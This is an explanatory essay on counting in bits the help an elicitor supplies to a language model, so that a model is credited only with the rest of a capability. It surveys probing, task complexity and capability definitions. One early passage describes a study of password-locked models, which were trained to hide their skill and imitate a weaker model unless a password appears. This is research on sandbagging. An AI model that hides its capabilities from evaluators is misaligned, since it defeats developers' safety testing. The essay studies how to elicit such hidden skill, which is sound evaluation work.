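# Counting the information an elicitor supplies when crediting a capability to a model

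## Who supplied the answer: the problem and the units

Capability elicitation means getting a machine-learning model to do as well as it can on a task, usually to find out what the model is capable of. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next and that people use to answer questions or write code. Developers measure the dangerous capabilities of these models before deciding whether to train them further or release them. A model that does badly when a tester simply asks may do much better with some help, but the help adds information, and part of that information may be what solved the task. One proposal is to measure the help in bits, the unit of information theory, and to credit the model only with what the help did not contain.

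A model's output depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts, and on its prompt, the text that someone sends it. Most learning happens in pre-training, on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that someone has picked for a purpose, so it also changes the weights. A demonstration is a worked example of the task, a question with a good answer. Demonstrations can go into the fine-tuning set or into the prompt, and putting them in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Using them in a prompt is known as few-shot learning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates it with translation: the prompt holds a few English sentences and their French versions, then a new English sentence, and the model continues the pattern by producing French. A zero-shot prompt only describes or implies the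 task.

Elicitation is any attempt to bring out a model's performance, and an elicitor is anyone who makes such an attempt, such as a safety tester, an ordinary user or somebody who has stolen the weights. Elicitation can unlock something the weights already contain, or teach the model something that the task needs and the weights lack. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" only for unlocking and calls teaching "creation". It also warns that the training method alone doesn't show which has happened, since good demonstrations may pass on behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) may only amplify what the model could already do. *Bits That Count* argues that a model that already has a dangerous skill but has not been given the right prompt poses a very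 different risk from a model that lacks the skill.

### When every network can do everything

A language model might fail a set of programming problems when given no examples, then succeed after seeing a few solved ones. With enough further training, it might succeed at whatever anyone asks of it, even reproducing a list of random answers.

Training on a few examples can easily turn a model's failure into success. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do good work only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance without the password. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations. One solved exercise does not contain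 enough information to teach a model to program, and the researchers knew the model already had the skill because they had hidden it themselves.

Older evidence on random answers comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which researchers trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels in place of the true ones and left the training settings unchanged. The networks fit the random labels perfectly, but their error on new pictures from CIFAR10, a collection with ten classes, was 90%, the same as guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that the same networks also do well on new pictures when trained with the true labels. A perfect score on the training pictures therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned to classify pictures or only memorized the labels.

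The trivialization worry is that if success after any amount of fine-tuning proves a model had the capability all along, then every sufficiently large network has every capability, and the word no longer separates one model from another. For example, a network big enough to fit a random list of labels for a set of pictures would count as capable of producing that list before it was trained on any of the labels. It would also count as capable of producing a second list that contradicts the first on every picture.

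Testing on fresh questions rules out memorized random lists, but the training may still have supplied the ability being tested. A network with random weights, trained for long enough on chess games, will play passable chess in positions it has never met, yet few people would conclude that the random weights could play chess. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that fine-tuning a model is training a new one that starts from the old one's weights, and that it differs from other training only in degree. If they are right, the chess example can't be dismissed just because it involves training and not fine-tuning.

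Forbidding changes to the weights and allowing only prompts does not help either. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) of fixed, finite size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The theorem doesn't establish this for any commercial model, but it shows that freezing the weights does not by itself stop the prompt from supplying the capability, since a long enough prompt can contain the whole program. Harding and Sharadin give a simpler example, in which a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34.

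Refusing to count anything a model does with help can underestimate its capability, because performance, what a model does on some occasion, differs from capability, what it could do. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room, or when distracted, he will get vases wrong without having lost the skill. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports something similar in small transformers whose weights implement a known procedure, such as sorting. After fine-tuning on another task at a very low learning rate, the sorting mechanism was still there, and the model had only learned to read its output from elsewhere. Higher learning rates could destroy the mechanism.

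So an account of capability has to allow some help but not all help. Harding and Sharadin reconstruct the working conception among practitioners as saying that a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it does so reliably. This protects Kevin, but it also lets in the trivialization worry, since nothing limits what the conditions may include.

Several works limit the help an elicitor may supply. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), on OpenAI's Codex models, accepts success after fine-tuning if the data are far fewer than in pre-training and the method draws on latent capabilities instead of adding new ones. The condition about latent capabilities assumes the distinction it is meant to draw, and "far fewer" is vague, since a thousandth of a trillion words is still a billion words. Greenblatt and colleagues, in a self-described informal account, say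 that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. Telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Harding and Sharadin ask instead whether the model's output is best explained as an attempt at the task, which they test by changing the question. If 23 becomes 24 in an addition problem and the answer remains 57, the model was not adding. This test detects a leaked answer but seems to miss the dictionary, because changing the French word changes the English word too, as it would for a model that could translate unaided.

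The amount of training needed looks like a more measurable limit, and Harding and Sharadin do allow that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the ability was there. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its experiments withheld the training targets for a particular skill, in chess, web text and SMILES (a notation for writing molecules as text), and returned them later. Once a model had reached the general competence at which an ordinary model of its size masters the skill, it needed only 30%, 24% and 38%, respectively, of the tokens (the units of text a model reads) that a fresh model needs. With further general progress, the number of tokens needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text for each unit on the paper's scale. The models thus came to need little data to learn a skill that their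 earlier training had never supervised. It is not obvious whether to call the skill latent at that point, and a threshold on training data will not settle the question.

### Bits, codes and programs

The limits all depend on how much the elicitor put in, which information theory can measure in bits. A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Ten bits settle a choice among 1,024, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. If a model gives an outcome probability p, a code built on the model's probabilities needs −log₂ p bits to state it. This is the outcome's codelength: 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit at probability 1/2, and 10 bits at 1/1,024. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, is this same codelength,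 so a model that predicts better needs fewer bits. Their excess description length, an estimate of the generalizable bits a model absorbs from its fine-tuning labels, is based on this equivalence. Much of the literature uses natural logarithms and counts in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Entropy is the average codelength when the code matches the true probabilities, and it measures how uncertain the outcome is beforehand. With 1,024 equally likely answers, the entropy is 10 bits. If one answer has a 99% probability and the others share the remainder equally, the entropy is less than 0.2 bits.

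Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one thing shortens the description of another. For a hint and an answer, it is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that remains once the hint is known. It is zero if the hint is unrelated to the answer, and equals the answer's full entropy if the hint always names the answer. Because mutual information is an average over every case that might have come up, it is a property of the elicitor's way of choosing hints, not of any single hint.

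Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a string without using probabilities, as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" need only a one-line program, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from strings to tasks, defining task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score. No procedure can compute either quantity in general, so researchers look for short programs and report the length of the shortest they find as an upper bound. Both quantities also depend on the programming language, though only up to a constant, which hardly matters for a program of a million bits but can be much larger than a hint worth nine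 bits.

### One hint, three measurements

Suppose an elicitor asks a model for the remainder when 77,188 is divided by 1,024. The answer is 388, one of 1,024 possible remainders that come up equally often over many such questions. The model gives 388 a probability of 1/1,024, no better than a blind guess, which leaves it 10 bits short of certainty. The elicitor then writes, "The answer is 388 or 901." The model now gives 388 a probability of 1/2, which leaves it 1 bit short, so the hint has moved its prediction by 9 bits.

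The hint has 25 characters, which take up 200 bits at the usual eight bits per character. If both sides know in advance that the hint will name two candidates, the elicitor only has to indicate which pair. The 1,024 numbers make 523,776 pairs, so 19 bits are enough. If both sides have also agreed to divide the numbers into 512 fixed pairs, the elicitor can send the number of the pair that holds the answer in 9 bits. The hint's length in bits therefore depends on the agreed code. The supplied bits, meaning the length of everything the elicitor sends when coded as briefly as possible, can be far fewer than the bits in the displayed text.

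The hint carried nine bits of information about the answer, because it cut 1,024 possibilities to two. In the 19-bit version, the other 10 bits specify the decoy, 901, and don't help find the remainder. This assumes that the elicitor chose the decoy at random and listed the two numbers in order of size. If the elicitor always put the right number first, a model that learned this pattern would get all 10 bits of the answer.

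In this case the information about the answer and the movement of the prediction are both 9 bits, but they can differ, as a few variants show. The length given for the stock instructions in the table assumes that the two sides share a list of sixteen, so 4 bits are enough to pick one.

| What the elicitor sends | Length, briefly coded | Information about the answer | Movement of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
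| "The answer is 388 or 901" | 19 bits | 9 bits | 9 bits |
| The same hint in a cipher the model cannot read | 19 bits | 9 bits | 0 bits |
| "Work it out step by step" | 4 bits | 0 bits | 9 bits |
| "Reply with a number from 0 to 1,023 only" | 4 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |

The cipher carries as much information as the plain hint for anyone who has the key, but none of it reaches the prediction. An elicitor who writes "work it out step by step" need not know the remainder and would send the same sentence for every question. If the model then does the division and puts probability 1/2 on 388, the 9 bits came from the question and the weights. Because the sentence recommends a method, it may still contain task-relevant bits, which are information about how to solve the task, without containing any about this answer.

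The last row shows that a large movement can leave the model still guessing. Suppose the model usually replied with an apology, and gave the bare reply "388" a probability of about one in a million (20 bits short). The instruction on format raises that probability to 1/1,024, which is the largest movement in the table. Movement can also be negative. A misleading hint that lowers the probability of 388 from 1/1,024 to 1/8,192 moves the prediction by minus 3 bits.

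Short help can also have a large effect by narrowing down which rule governs the data. Donoway and colleagues point out that a one-bit label can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and the answer to a question is "yes" under one rule and "no" under the other 1,023. If the label is "yes", only one rule remains possible, so the label has removed 10 bits of uncertainty, although a plain code for yes or no needs just one bit. The label's codelength under the learner's own predictions is also 10 bits, because the learner had given "yes" a probability of only 1/1,024. Averaged over all the rules that might have been true, the label is worth about a hundredth of a bit, because it is nearly always "no". Anyone who counts the bits in a piece of help has to choose between what that piece did and what help of its kind does on average,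 and here the two counts differ by a factor of nearly a thousand.

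## The crediting rule and the argument for it

The proposal to credit a model only with what the help did not contain rests on a short argument:

1. If a model fails without an intervention and succeeds with it, the success shows what the model and the intervention can do together.
2. It is possible to measure, in bits, how much information the task needs.
3. It is possible to measure how much of that information the intervention contained, and to subtract it.
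4. Whatever remains came from the model.

Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 10,000 bits long. A model fails at the task when a tester simply asks, and the shortest prompt that makes it succeed is 300 bits long. The model gets credit for the difference, 9,700 bits. If the shortest successful prompt were 9,900 bits long, the model would get credit for only 100, and it would be fairer to say that the tester had done the task.

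### Objections to each step

A success with help may be luck, in which case it may show nothing about either the model or the help. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could, by chance, give any answer that a real model gives. The usual remedy is to require success across many questions. Task complexity already includes this requirement, since a program's score on a task is its average over all the questions that might come up.

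A harder problem is that "together" assumes a border between the model and the intervention. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They place the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and the procedure for choosing a token from the scores outside the model, and say that drawing the border there is largely a convention. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the tokenizer as part of the weights, and let programs use Python and all its libraries without adding to the bit count. A convention is good enough for comparing models if it stays the same throughout the comparison, but a figure like 300 bits has no meaning until the border is specified. If the uncounted libraries included a chess engine, chess would need very few bits with or without the model, so no model could get much credit for it.

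The objection to measuring what a task needs is that no procedure can find the shortest program in general. Perez, Kiela and Cho accept this in *Rissanen Data Analysis* and estimate the program's length instead. They argue that an extra input helps with a dataset exactly when the shortest program that produces the labels is shorter with that input than without it. They estimate the length by online coding, in which a sender and a receiver both have the questions and the sender transmits the answers in blocks. After each block, both train the same model on all the answers sent so far, and the sender uses that model's predictions to encode the next block. The estimate is the total number of bits sent, which is small when a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern.

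Perez and colleagues checked the method on computer-generated questions about images, where they knew which help ought to matter. For example, when the question was whether a picture has more cubes than spheres, the help was the number of each. When they supplied all the intermediate answers, the estimated length fell for all three kinds of question they tried. It fell most for comparisons, which those answers settle without the picture. The estimates moved in the right direction, which is a fair reply to the complaint that the quantity can't be measured. This does not show that any single estimate is close to the true length.

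The same help is worth different amounts to different models, so no fixed number can be subtracted for every model. Perez and colleagues also studied HotpotQA, a set of questions written so that the answer depends on two Wikipedia paragraphs, and helped the models by marking the paragraphs most likely to matter. The marks shortened the code more for a network trained from scratch than for a network of the same design that started from pre-trained weights. For the pre-trained network, the percentage reduction rose as the network improved and then fell. Perez and colleagues suspect that a model needs some minimum grasp of a task before the help is useful, and that later it can learn the same thing from the data.

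In an extreme case of this difficulty, the weights contain a random 1,000-bit string, the elicitor sends another 1,000-bit string, and the answer has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Neither string alone carries any information about the answer. The answer needs 1,000 bits and the elicitor sent 1,000, so the rule gives the model no credit, even though the string in its weights was indispensable.

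The reply is that the model deserves no credit here, at least if credit means the bits it saves. An elicitor who can work out which string to send already knows the answer, and could have sent it in 1,000 bits to a machine with no model. The same reply covers help that repeats what the model already has. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress prompts and training examples using the model's own predictions, so anything the model could have predicted takes up almost no bits. They subtract only what was new to the model, and that amount can differ between models.

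The last claim is that the remainder came from the model and not from the question. A hard-looking problem can contain its own answer, in the sense that anyone with enough time could derive it. But the shortest program that doesn't use the model gets the same question and runs on the same machine, so the subtraction removes anything they provide.

The information left after the subtraction is in the weight file, but information in a file is not always an ability of the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a definition in which the program receives the weights as data and need not run the network. If a developer hid a compressed chess engine in an unused part of the file, a short program could unpack it, and the model would get credit for chess. That is the right result for measuring what a thief would gain by stealing the file, but it is odd as a description of what the network can do.

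### Threshold, difference and ratio

The crediting rule has at least three versions. Let N be the bits a task needs without the model and R the bits it still needs when a program can use the weights. The threshold version credits the model with the capability if R is below some budget b. The difference version credits the model with N − R bits. The ratio version divides that difference by N, which gives the share of the task the model covers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the threshold and the difference.

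The three versions can rank the same tasks differently. In the table, the budget is 500 bits.

| Task | Bits needed alone (N) | Bits needed with the model (R) | Within 500 bits? | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | No | 999,000 | 99.9% |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | Yes | 900 | 90% |
| C | 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 | No | 5,000,000 | 50% |

Task A ranks first by ratio, task C ranks first by difference, and only task B passes the threshold. Raising the budget from 500 to 2,000 bits lets A pass as well, and the table gives no basis for choosing between the two budgets. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to pick a single budget and score, so they report the whole trade-off between them.

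The versions give different results because they measure different things. If the worry is that a user with little expertise will get a dangerous result out of a model, the relevant measure is R, the information the user still has to supply. The savings on task C are enormous, but a user who can't supply the remaining five million bits gets nothing from them. The difference is more relevant to whether releasing a model's weights makes a dangerous task easier, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest it for that purpose. The ratio is useful for dividing credit on a single task but poor for comparing tasks, since a task that falls from 2 bits to 1 has the same ratio as task C.

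A threshold at least puts all kinds of help on one scale. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, instead sorts capabilities by the method that brings them out. It treats a capability as latent if prompting or steering (changing the network's internal activity while it runs) is enough, and as absent if the model needs explicit training. Read literally, this makes a skill latent if a fifty-page manual in the prompt produces it and absent if the model needs training on one example. Measured in bits, the manual would be the larger intervention.

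The threshold is also the easiest version to test. Any program that works gives an upper bound on R, so finding one short enough proves that the model passes, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it fails, since a better search might succeed. Calculating the difference also requires an estimate of N, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't measure because finding the shortest program that does, say, school mathematics without any pre-trained model is too hard. Subtracting an upper bound on R from an upper bound on N doesn't bound the credit in either direction, because overestimating N makes the model look better than it is and overestimating R makes it look worse.

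One limit on the difference requires no experiment. A program that does the task alone could include the model's weights, so N is at most the length of the weight file plus R, give or take a small constant. So a model can't get credit for more bits than its file contains. This limit is loose, since seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits.

### Computers, lookup tables, libraries and random networks

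A universal computer can do any computable task if its input contains the right program, but intuitively it has no capability of its own. The difference and the ratio both give it a score of about zero, because the program is as long on this computer as it was without it, apart from a constant. The same is true of the transformer in *Ask, and it shall be given* when its prompt contains the program. With a budget of 2,000 bits, however, the threshold version wrongly credits a blank computer with task B, because B needs only 1,000 bits even without the computer. A threshold therefore needs a second condition, that the task be hard without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include that condition when they use their threshold to state the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that pre-training supplies nearly all of a language model's knowledge and later training mostly brings it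 to the surface.

A lookup table in the prompt is a more practical worry. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the correct answers have no pattern that a short program could use. A table of answers takes 2,000 bits. If a model gets full marks only because the tester pasted in the table, it gets credit for little more than finding the right row. Now suppose the model already answers 700 questions correctly. The tester needs about 875 bits to identify the 300 wrong answers and about 475 more to correct them. That is roughly 1,350 bits of help, so the model gets credit for about 650 of the 2,000. If the task has an endless supply of new questions, a table for these 1,000 hardly raises the score.

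The library of all possible books comes from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. If each book is a million bits long, there are 2^1,000,000 books, and one of them contains a perfect solution to task A. But a shelf mark that picks out one of these books must also be a million bits long, so the reader who writes it down has supplied the whole solution, and the library gets no credit. This is the purest case of the trivialization worry, and counting the bits the reader supplies handles it well.

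By contrast, a smaller library of 1,024 books, one of which solves task A, needs shelf marks of only 10 bits. The collection therefore gets 999,990 bits of credit, which seems right, because somebody had to choose those books out of all the possible ones. Pre-training plays a similar part for a model. However, a reader who does not know the shelf mark may have to open all 1,024 books, and the 10 bits do not include that work. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the final program, not the length of the procedure that found it, so an elicitor can use weeks of computing and a large dataset to find a very short prompt, and the count will include only the prompt.

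Random networks are the hardest of these cases to judge by eye. A large network with random weights can contain a smaller network, called a strong lottery ticket, that does well at some task without any training. The elicitor only chooses which weights to switch off, and the list of choices is the mask. For a million weights, a mask takes up to a million bits, or about 469,000 if it keeps one weight in ten. If a 469,000-bit mask made a random network do task A, the network would seem to deserve credit for the other 531,000 bits.

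A random network with a mask doesn't earn significant credit for task A, because a short program can generate random-looking weights from a small seed. That program plus the mask would do the task without any model, in about 469,000 bits. Discovering the mask would show that N was never a million, and the credit would fall to almost nothing. A researcher who hadn't thought of masks would still use the higher figure and credit a random network with half the task. In practice, random weights seem to save very little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got a best score of 1.1% on school mathematics from a randomly initialised seven-billion-weight model.

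Adversarial reprogramming raises the same problem for trained networks. An attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image given to a classifier, which makes it perform a different task, such as counting squares. An ordinary colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can hold about 1.2 million bits. Without an estimate of N for the new task, nobody can tell whether the classifier's weights or the pattern supplied most of the information needed to perform it.

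### The dispute over probes

Researchers in language processing met the same problem in the late 2010s, when they wanted to know whether networks trained only to predict text had learned grammar. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on a network's representations (the lists of numbers it computes for each word) and left the network unchanged. If the probe could tell nouns from verbs, they took this as evidence that the network represented the difference. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether the probe had instead learned the task. They pointed out that if a representation preserves everything about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

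To separate what a representation encodes from what a probe learns by itself, Hewitt and Liang built control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On the representations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it was far better at memorizing but barely better at grammar. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

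Selectivity is an early measure similar to the crediting rule. The elicitor supplies a classifier, called a probe, instead of a prompt, and the researcher subtracts the accuracy the probe could have reached by itself. But a difference in accuracy, such as 26 points, doesn't measure how much information the probe supplied.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. They defined the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a grammatical label. A probe's prediction error gives a lower bound on that quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they argued that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complex.

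Pimentel and colleagues then argued that a network's representation of a sentence can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, because processing data can't add information to it. Under a mild assumption, it contains exactly as much. If credit means mutual information with the answer, all of it therefore goes to the text and none to the language model. They concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Their own practical measure compared BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, with a control given only the identity of each word. BERT beat the control on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and it held at most 12% more information about grammatical relations between words. Like other measures based on subtraction, theirs can give a negative estimate of the gain even though the true gain can't be negative.

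The method in Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) comes closest to the present rule. It measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. The total includes the bits the probe itself requires, counted either by encoding the probe's weights or through online coding. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, a probe got 93.7% of the real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% of the random ones right. Judged by accuracy, the layer encoded the random tags better, but the real tags took 163 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 267. On this layer, the random tags had higher accuracy than the real ones with eight of ten probe designs, but they never had a shorter codelength.

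Voita and Titov also tested a random network, by replacing everything above ELMo's lowest layer with random weights. In a second tagging experiment, encoding the labels took 483 kilobits with the lowest layer alone, 273 with random layers on top, and 209 with the first trained layer. Most of the saving came without training the upper layers, presumably because even random layers mix in information from neighbouring words. The credit due to those layers is therefore 274 kilobits if the baseline is the lowest layer and 64 if it is a random network of the same design, and these measurements don't determine which baseline to use.

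Later work did not settle the argument. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with the control used by Pimentel and colleagues on English, French and Spanish, and found that the two largely agreed in practice. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt in place of a classifier. Its probe got 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random tags is due to the probe alone. A network that keeps track of which word is which makes the tags easier to memorize, so part of the control score may come from the network. This is a problem for any rule that uses a control to measure the elicitor's share. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the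 inner workings of models, still presents selectivity as the way to interpret a probe's accuracy.

### Chollet's discount for priors and experience

A second precursor is the definition of intelligence in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying training data. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and how far the test situations differ from the training ones. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and practise equally, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

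His formal set-up distinguishes a learning system from the program it produces. For example, a procedure for training game-playing networks counts as an intelligent system, and the network it produces for one game is a "skill program". During training, the system receives situations and feedback and produces new skill programs. The evaluation then tests the last skill program on new situations, without the system that produced it.

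The crediting rule and Chollet's measure both discount outside contributions, but the rule subtracts only the elicitor's help. A model that memorized a million chess positions in pre-training therefore gets full credit under the rule for what it learned, whereas Chollet's measure would count those positions as experience and give the model a lower score for needing so many. How a model acquired its knowledge matters to a researcher comparing learning methods, but not to a tester who wants to know whether the model is dangerous today.

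Chollet discounts priors about the world but not priors about how to learn, which he counts as intelligence. He admits that the line between them is partly subjective, and that an innate ability to navigate in two dimensions could fall on either side. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) objects that it is unclear how to weigh built-in structure against experience when comparing two agents, and mentions the suggestion that humans are born with a structure for learning language. Chollet deals with this by fixing the priors in advance. He proposes that a test should assume only four kinds of innate knowledge, about objects, agents, numbers and geometry, and should describe them exhaustively. This is the same remedy as fixing the border between model and intervention before counting. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that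 intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

### A capability as a disposition

Harding and Sharadin define capability without counting bits, by treating it as a disposition, a fact about what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass, for example, is fragile if it would break when struck. On their account, a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", and it tries when an attempt at the task is the best explanation of its output. To test this, a tester asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers that were not attempts, and checks whether the model reliably gets the rest right under at least one set.

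Under both Harding and Sharadin's account and the bit count, a model gets no credit for the 57 that a user dictated in advance. Under the bit count, this is because the prompt contained the sum. The two differ when the prompt contains a French–English dictionary. Harding and Sharadin's test does not seem to rule out credit in that case, whereas the bit count attributes all of the dictionary's information to the elicitor.

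In other cases the bit count gives a model more credit than Harding and Sharadin would. They describe experiments on BERT, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes when the two sentences shared most of their words. If nobody helped the model, there is nothing to subtract, and it gets full credit for the score. Harding and Sharadin would deny it the capability, because it was doing something else that happened to give the right answers. A defender of the count can fairly reply that the tester chose a bad task, and that adding sentence pairs on which the shortcuts fail would expose the problem. But to decide which pairs to add, the tester has to ask what the model was doing, which is Harding and Sharadin's question.

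Harding and Sharadin's account also has no natural way to express degree. They argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it try less often but leaves the underlying ability unchanged. A model that complies after a 20-bit prompt and one that complies only after a 20-million-bit prompt can both count as able, because suitable conditions exist for both. The account can exclude the most extreme prompts and software, since they say it is appropriate to treat the result as a new model if the scaffolding around a model becomes complex enough. They don't say how complex that is, and a limit in bits would be one way to set that threshold. To grade difficulty, they suggest measuring the computing power that fine-tuning takes to bring a capability out. A thousand passes over one training example takes more computing power than a single pass over a hundred examples of the same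 length, but a count of bits would normally reverse that ranking.

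## The shortest program that makes a model do the task

The crediting rule needs a figure for R, the number of bits a task still takes when a program can use the model's weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to estimate it. They wanted to settle an argument about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023 after getting a pre-trained model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples. Later supporters changed only a few of a model's weights, or left the weights alone and wrote a better prompt. The three methods had no common scale, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues turned each into a computer program and measured its length.

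### Tasks, scores and program lengths

In their definition, a task has four parts: the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function that grades an output for a given input. For school mathematics, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the scoring function gives 1 to "five" and 0 to a wrong answer. A program's score is its average grade over inputs drawn from the distribution. With T for the task, δ for the score to reach, P for a program, len(P) for its length in bits and θ for the model's weights, the three central quantities are:

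- task complexity: C(T_δ) = the smallest len(P) for which P scores at least δ;
- conditional task complexity: C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest len(P) for which P, when it can also read θ, scores at least δ;
- the information the model contains about the task: I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

The last of these is the difference N − R from the crediting rule. It can't fall below zero by more than a small constant, since a program doesn't have to use the weights.

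Kolmogorov complexity is defined for one fixed string, but a task can have infinitely many inputs, and machine learning rarely aims at perfect answers, so the definition does not fit here. A score of 90% may take far fewer bits than a score of 100%, so a task has a separate complexity for each score. The credit a model gets also depends on the score. On a four-option exam where each letter is equally often correct, a program that always prints "A" scores 25%. That program is only a few bits long and uses no model, so every model's credit at 25% is about zero. At 90%, a model's credit could be very large.

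### Why every estimate is an upper bound

No general procedure can work out these lengths. Suppose a calculator program could find the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. A short search program could then use the calculator to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above some huge number, say a trillion bits. But the two programs together would print that string using far fewer than a trillion bits, which contradicts its complexity, so the calculator can't exist. No general procedure can work out task complexity either, because printing a given string is itself a task, with no input and one correct output.

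Any program that works gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, both at its own score and at every lower score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues try many programs and keep those that no other program beats on both length and score. This gives them a curve of length against score that lies on or above the true curve. They can't tell how far above, because someone might still find a shorter program. Their scores are also estimates, because they come from finite test sets.

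The choice of machine changes a task's complexity by at most a constant, because one machine can emulate another. If machine A can emulate machine B, any program written for B will run on A once the emulator is attached, so the task's complexity on A exceeds its complexity on B by at most about the length of the emulator. The same holds in the other direction if B can emulate A, and the length of each emulator doesn't depend on the task.

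Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not count the Python libraries their programs use. On a machine without those libraries, each program would have to include the code for loading and running language models, which would add millions of bits. The theorem only limits how much a program's length can change between machines, so a new machine may lengthen one task's program more than another's. If one model needs 300 fewer bits than another for some task, it could need more on a different machine.

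### Three kinds of program

A prompt program stores a few worked examples, puts them in front of each question and runs the unchanged model. One version, URIAL, adds a hand-written explanation of the task.

The program stores a prompt that has been compressed with the model itself, which keeps the program short. The compression method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives every possible next token a slice as wide as the probability the model assigns to it. It then moves into the slice of the token that comes next and divides that slice in the same way. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final slice is 1/64 wide, and it takes about 6 bits to name a number inside it. Naming three tokens directly from a vocabulary of 128,000 would take 51 bits. Anyone with the same model can compute the same slices and recover the text. To save time, Vergara-Browne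 and colleagues calculate the compressed size from the model's probabilities without writing out the code.

A data program stores compressed training examples instead of a prompt. It unpacks a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to unpack the next batch. It starts answering questions after it has trained the model on all the examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples, as well as the full training sets. The scheme resembles the online coding of Perez and colleagues.

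An adapter program stores the result of training instead of the training examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual method, freezes each large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that training changes only the thin ones. At 16 bits per value, the program's length in bits is 16 times the number of trained values, plus the length of the script. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many values each layer needs and how precisely to store them.

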